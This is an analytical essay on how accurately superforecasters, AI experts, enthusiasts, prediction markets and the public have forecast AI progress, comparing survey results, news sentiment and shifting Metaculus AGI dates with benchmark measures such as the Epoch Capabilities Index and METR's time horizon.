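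### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in those threats and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, partly to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

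Both groups were badly surprised by AI. The table gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
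| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The four outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models.

The participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. This weakens the idea that superforecasters get AI wrong simply because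 they expect less change than experts, although their caution did make their errors on hydrogen and carbon capture smaller.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy. A comparison group of educated members of the public was less accurate than the median participant by 1.82 standard deviations, the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. That is strong evidence that skill matters. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the recent trend.

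The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was probably a little better than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. The institute points out that the questions suited these formulas, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Questions with more sudden changes might favour people, but participants did badly on the AI questions, which did involve rapid change.

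The tournament also tested whether people who do well on short-term questions deserve more trust on long-term ones. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

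### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did much better over one year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected 421 forecasts for the end of 2025, mostly from its newsletter readers and followers on X. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, 73 percent had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, and half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

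| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
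| Americans calling technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first five starting points are the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. All five benchmark forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change, though only slightly on SWE-Bench Verified. The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exact. Epoch AI doesn't compare the forecasts with an extension of the existing trend, so they may add nothing to what the trend would have predicted. It explains the Cybench error by saying that some respondents hadn't extended the trend or expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that would attract scrutiny. This suggests that some respondents would have done better by extending the trend.

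The revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low for two reasons. AI Digest gave respondents an out-of-date figure of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The forecast implies growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion starting from $6.4 billion, so the old figure explains around 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew almost fivefold.

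Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put the chance of a rise at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risk, and all three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Many respondents thought models wouldn't give beginners much help with biological weapons.

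The respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow, as one would expect of people who think about AI so much. They forecast that the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem would rise about fivefold. It rose by half, so a forecast of no change would have been far closer. Polls had found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but people can worry about AI and still think prices or immigration matter more.

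Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a short period did not indicate whose long-term view to believe. A respondent could also expect fast progress on benchmarks and slow progress in the economy, in which case the two groups had little reason to differ on most of these questions.

### A million forecasts

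Two or three dozen questions are too few to show much about the habits of forecasters in general. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms. Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and Metaculus collects probabilities without trading. The forecasts cover twelve subjects and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. The study appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026, and its preprint was titled *The knowability of the future*.

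The team mainly tested calibration, for example whether events that forecasters gave a 70 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time. The forecasts were calibrated across the whole collection. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, calls the result unsurprising and says you can't beat it.

If 30 percent of the events on a list eventually happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. But forecasts also need to separate the events that will happen from those that won't. Gilead's team found that forecasts were calibrated within the first quarter of a contract's life, and that they became more accurate later mainly because forecasters got better at telling these apart.

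The overall result also hides errors on particular subjects. According to NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site, the forecasts were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. A technological event forecast at 60 percent is therefore probably somewhat less likely than that.

This may only appear to conflict with the 2022 tournament, where forecasters underestimated AI progress. Many questions on these platforms ask whether a specific event will happen by a deadline, and launches get delayed. The tournament's AI questions asked how high a score would go, and people tend to underestimate scores that are rising quickly. The study's technology category also includes much that is unrelated to AI.

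Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's older analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple rule based on how often such events had happened before, but its advantage was about 70 percent as large on the AI questions as on all the questions. Either AI is harder to forecast or the site's questions about it are harder.

### The expert panel

Each of these forecasts was collected only once. To follow the same people over time, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to question it every month until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group are especially engaged participants from earlier studies. The institute weights them to match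 the American population, but as with Pew's panel, this may not make them typical.

This public expects less AI progress than the experts do, whereas in 2018 the public expected more. Its forecasts implied less progress than the experts' on 71 percent of questions and more on 21 percent. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, while the public predicted 10 percent. The experts predicted that driverless cars would provide 20 percent of ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27 percent, while the public predicted 12 percent.

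The four kinds of expert agreed surprisingly well. When the institute compared each pair on each question, 7.8 percent of the differences were statistically significant, not far above the 5 percent expected by chance. So economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than people who work at AI companies. This agreement doesn't show that the experts were right, since they would also agree if they all shared the same error.

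One of the panel's best-known results caused a dispute. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that experts gave the rapid one a 23 percent chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in December 2030. A reader pointed out that someone could answer "30 percent" whether they were almost certain of that share or barely confident in it.

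The two readings agree only if the panel will be unanimous. In that case, an expert who thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose the rapid description in 2030 should expect it to get an average share of 23 percent. But an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, and thinks 20 percent of colleagues will call it rapid anyway, would answer 20 percent while believing the chance of rapid progress to be about zero. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid description.

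AI has already reached two of the milestones in the panel's long-range questions. In 2025, 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 percent or less. The median expert correctly thought this more likely than not, but it happened 14 years before the deadline.

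Questions about whether AI will reach a milestone by a given date can be settled early only if progress is fast. A forecast that something won't happen by 2030 can't be confirmed until then. The panel's record so far will therefore look too cautious even if its forecasts turn out to be balanced overall. The question on white-collar employment should be especially useful, because it will show whether the experts' judgement improved on a simple extrapolation. Extending the trend gives growth of 6.8 percent by 2030, but the median expert forecast was 2 percent.

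### When AI would match the forecasters

The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects. The benchmark compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on questions about future events. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to achieve this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

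Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues against reading these dates as enthusiasm. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are reasonable. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps a machine more than judgement would. The institute also tests many systems, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. Some superforecasters gave an early date for these reasons. At the time, superforecasters were still well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, with an error score of 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI.

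A few months later, in July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

The panel was asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, not when it would match them. Cassi's result had a p-value of 0.41, which is too high to establish that either Cassi or the superforecasters are ahead. The institute says the evidence fits parity better than superiority, and that its comparison with answers from 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

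A separate contest on Metaculus compares bots' forecasts with human forecasts made at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

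In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. If they confirm that AI is ahead, all three groups on the panel will have predicted too late a date, the superforecasters by about two years and the public by about seven.

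## AI news coverage, online opinion and the moving date of AGI

Surveys take weeks to run, but newspapers appear every day, so some economists measure mood by scoring the tone of articles. They have tested these indexes much as others tested the Michigan index. Coverage of AI also swings between excitement and gloom, and the dates that forecasters give for AGI move earlier and later. Both kinds of change can be compared with what AI systems later did.

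### How to score an article

The oldest method of scoring an article's sentiment counts the positive and negative words and subtracts one total from the other. This mixes subjects together, because one article may report both a booming stock market and rising unemployment. *Forecasting with Economic News* (Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, 2022) scored only the words that depend grammatically on a chosen term, such as "economy" or "inflation", in 6.6 million articles from six American newspapers between 1980 and 2019.

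Their program finds sentences containing the term, drops those about other countries, and identifies the words that describe the term. It scores those words using a dictionary of 3,181 entries, which 15 people rated between −1 and 1. Suppose a newspaper reports that the manufacturing sector "has carried the brunt" of a slowdown. The program links "manufacturing sector" to "carried", which scores 0, and then to "brunt", which scores −0.125, so the sentence scores −0.125. A word such as "not" reverses the sign. The day's index is the sum of its sentence scores, so it falls when newspapers print more gloomy sentences as well as when they print gloomier ones. The monthly index is the average of the daily figures.

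An article's tone score can have the wrong sign for the outcome. "Interest" is a positive word in the dictionary, so a report that interest rates have risen counts as good news, even though it is bad news for borrowers. A regression can correct for this by giving that index a negative weight. Articles about AI would raise the same problem, since one advance can be good news about capability and bad news about jobs.

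### What news text adds to economic forecasts

The American out-of-sample test ran from 2002 to 2019. Its baseline contained past values of the outcome and three published indexes, one built from 85 monthly economic series and another from 105 financial ones. Two of the three indexes didn't exist in 2002, so the baseline was better informed than a forecaster of the time. Barbaglia and colleagues then added news indexes on six topics, one at a time, and averaged the six forecasts. The average beat the baseline for industrial production, employment and consumer prices, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.020. For GDP growth the p-value was 0.143, so the improvement could easily be luck.

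News sentiment lowered the typical error only slightly, by at most 5.5 percent for GDP growth and inflation, 2.7 percent for employment and 1.2 percent for industrial production. The paper doesn't state whether these are out-of-sample errors. The gains came mostly around 2004, during the Great Recession and in 2015–16.

The same economists, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, tested news text more strictly in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* (2024). They used 27 million articles, machine-translated into English, from 26 newspapers in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Britain. Their baseline included production, prices, unemployment, past GDP growth and six confidence indexes from the European Union's surveys of businesses and consumers, so any gain from the news had to come from information the surveys had missed.

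The test covered 2007 to 2019. In several countries, news text cut the mean squared error by more than 20 percent at some horizons, or about 11 percent in the typical error. It helped most one to four quarters ahead, when the average of the six forecasts was significantly better than the baseline in all five countries. In Germany and Britain, though, only the index about the financial sector gave a gain above 10 percent. Much of the improvement in Spain, Italy and France came from the recessions between 2008 and 2013, so the case for news text, like that for consumer surveys, depends heavily on a few turning points.

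One reason may be that sentiment changes in jumps. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the Michigan index from July 2014 to September 2026. The ten months with the largest moves were 7 percent of the months but accounted for 41 percent of the total squared change. Each coincided with a public shock, such as the pandemic lockdowns or the 2022 peak in petrol prices. They picked those months by the size of the move, and a shock is easy to find for almost any month in such an eventful decade. The index added almost nothing to forecasts of the next month's home building, vehicle sales and spending on durable goods.

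### Two measures of AI progress

Nobody seems to have run this kind of regression on news about AI, so the next best thing is to compare the best-known swings in mood with two measures of capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on an arbitrary scale. According to Globaia, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and refits the index as new results arrive, which can shift old scores by a few points. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

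Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from the score of OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 gives about 167, so the record was roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that AI can handle. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. A model with an 80 percent horizon of three hours completes four in five tasks that take an expert about three hours.

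### Four swings in mood

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from training ever larger models, and people began to say that scaling had hit a wall. The reporters had talked to people inside the companies, and their account of scaling was fair. GPT-4.5, a very large model without the new reasoning ability, came out in February 2025 and scored 138, five points below o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in December. But the companies had already found another way to improve their models, and anyone who took the reports to mean that AI was slowing down was wrong within about five weeks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, a month before the reports.

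The next swing came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent in a day. Investors feared that good AI no longer needed so many chips, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up. R1 scored 140, three points behind o1, but the gap then widened. In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149, while GPT-5.5 Pro, released a day earlier, scored 162. In July, Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, came within about five points of the record.

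GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out on 7 August 2025. Users complained online that it was hardly better than the models it replaced, and OpenAI soon brought back a model it had withdrawn. GPT-5 scored 150, only 2.5 points above the previous record, which was two months old. But the trend from o1-mini predicted 149 for that date, so GPT-5 was on schedule. METR put its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. GPT-5 also scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but OpenAI had released most of that improvement in stages, so users were already used to it.

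In autumn 2026, the AI news came from mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and more than six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

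This is the best evidence of sentiment anticipating AI progress, because the respondents could judge the work and much bigger results followed. But they were also reacting to progress they had already seen, since AI had saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September. And their answers were about their careers, which depend on university budgets as well as on what AI can prove.

The table shows how far the record on Epoch AI's index rose in the six months before and after each swing. At the trend of 14 points a year, it would rise 7 points in six months.

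| Swing in mood | Date used | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scaling has hit a wall" | 15 November 2024 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 27 January 2025 | 13 | 5 |
| Disappointment with GPT-5 | 15 August 2025 | 7 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 20 November 2026 | 12 | not yet known |

Progress sped up a little after the talk of a wall, slowed after the DeepSeek scare and barely changed after GPT-5. Forecasting the trend of 7 points each time would have missed by 3, 2 and 1 points, but Epoch AI fitted that trend to these same months, so this test makes it look more accurate than it is. A single release can move the record by 6 points, so differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful.

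### The date on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus have been giving dates for AGI since 2020. The question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a system to pass exams, convince a judge who is trying to expose it as a machine, and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not meet any of the conditions.

| When | Median date for AGI |
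|---|---|
| 2022 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2033 |
| late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The first two dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The July 2025 date is in *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the October one is on a page for a related Metaculus question by Anthony (2020), and Longterm Wiki kept a copy of the March 2026 one. The other two come directly from Metaculus.

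The largest shift in the forecast date of AGI, about 25 years in a single year, came as ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Progress at the frontier did not speed up immediately. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and thirteen months later the record was still below 128. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024. The forecasters may have foreseen this acceleration, or they may have reacted to ChatGPT and been lucky.

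Forecasters had already pushed the date back to 2033 by July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so the move was not a reaction to it. The change followed several slow months, with the record rising only 5 points between late January and late July. Progress picked up shortly afterwards, and the record rose 8 points in the next six months.

The median dates forecast in February 2025 and December 2026 are only eleven days apart, although the median should move later when AGI doesn't arrive. In February 2025 the forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by October 2026, 50 percent by April 2030 and 75 percent by April 2038. October 2026 passed without AGI. Without other news, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5 percent, halfway through the remaining 75 percent. If the probability is spread evenly between April 2030 and April 2038, that date is in the spring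 of 2034. The news since February 2025 has therefore made the median about four years earlier than it would have been from waiting alone.

### Forecasters who change their minds

An average can also move because different people are answering, which *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* gives as a reason to follow named individuals. Metaculus had about 1,500 forecasters on this question in February 2025 and 1,900 in December 2026.

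FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These revisions are not independent, because the forecasters follow the same releases and read one another's posts.

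The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, explains its revisions more fully than most. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described this as backpedalling. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the group replied that it had never been confident in 2027, and that some reports had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median in its new one. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as forecasts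 of AGI usually do, so these reports made the revision look larger than it was.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. But in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again.

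The largest change came on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that in 2027 a company would probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Until then, the most bullish of the group had given that a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post from 18 November, collects similar revisions by others, along with the views of many sceptics. Metaculus lists *Q3.5 Timelines Update* among the key factors for its own question. A single METR estimate can therefore look to a reader like three or four separate signals.

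### What the expert panel changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel avoids the problem of changing membership, because researchers can compare the same people's answers over time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI, but the panel had not answered that question before. The median expert expected a majority of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, and the median superforecaster by 2047, provided that it happens this century. The definition requires AI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This demanding definition probably explains part of the gap of about twenty years between the panel and Metaculus.

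The panel did answer one question twice, rating AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. About three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points between June 2025 and late April 2026. Opinion therefore moved in the same direction as progress, but only slightly.

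### Which came first

The seven episodes are the four swings in mood and three shifts in the expected date of AGI, which moved earlier in 2022–23, later in 2025 and earlier again from the start of 2026. All seven came after a release, a leak or a run of test results. Six are old enough to show whether progress then sped up or slowed down as the new mood or date implied.

In one case, the pace of progress clearly changed in the direction the forecasts implied. The record rose by 9 points in the six months before April 2026 and by 15 in the seven months after, as forecasters who had moved their dates earlier would have expected. But the AI Futures Project had moved its date partly because progress on METR's measurements had already sped up, so someone who extended the latest trend would have made the same change. The shift of 2022–23 also came before an acceleration, but there was a slow year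 in between. In the other four cases the pace held roughly steady or changed in the opposite direction.

Six episodes are too few to settle the question. If each had an even chance of pointing the right way, at most one success in six would happen about 11 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the episodes overlap and share the same few releases. The starting dates and the six-month window are also debatable, as is whether the DeepSeek scare implied anything about the pace of frontier progress.

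Good forecasters should also revise their AGI dates after real news. If you expect your estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 to rise from 40 to 50 percent next month, you already have a reason to say 50 today. A careful forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable and come in response to unexpected events. Ignoring METR's November estimate because it was "only news" would have meant discarding information. Following events is a fault only if forecasters revise too much or too little, which we can check by testing whether their errors are predictable, as economists do with inflation forecasts.

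AGI dates can't be checked this way yet because there is no outcome to score them against, but the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to score. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon had doubled from 1.5 hours every four and a half months, the rate Lifland published in early April, it would have reached about 5.4 hours by the end of December. On this measure, even the superforecasters reacted too little to a publicly available trend.
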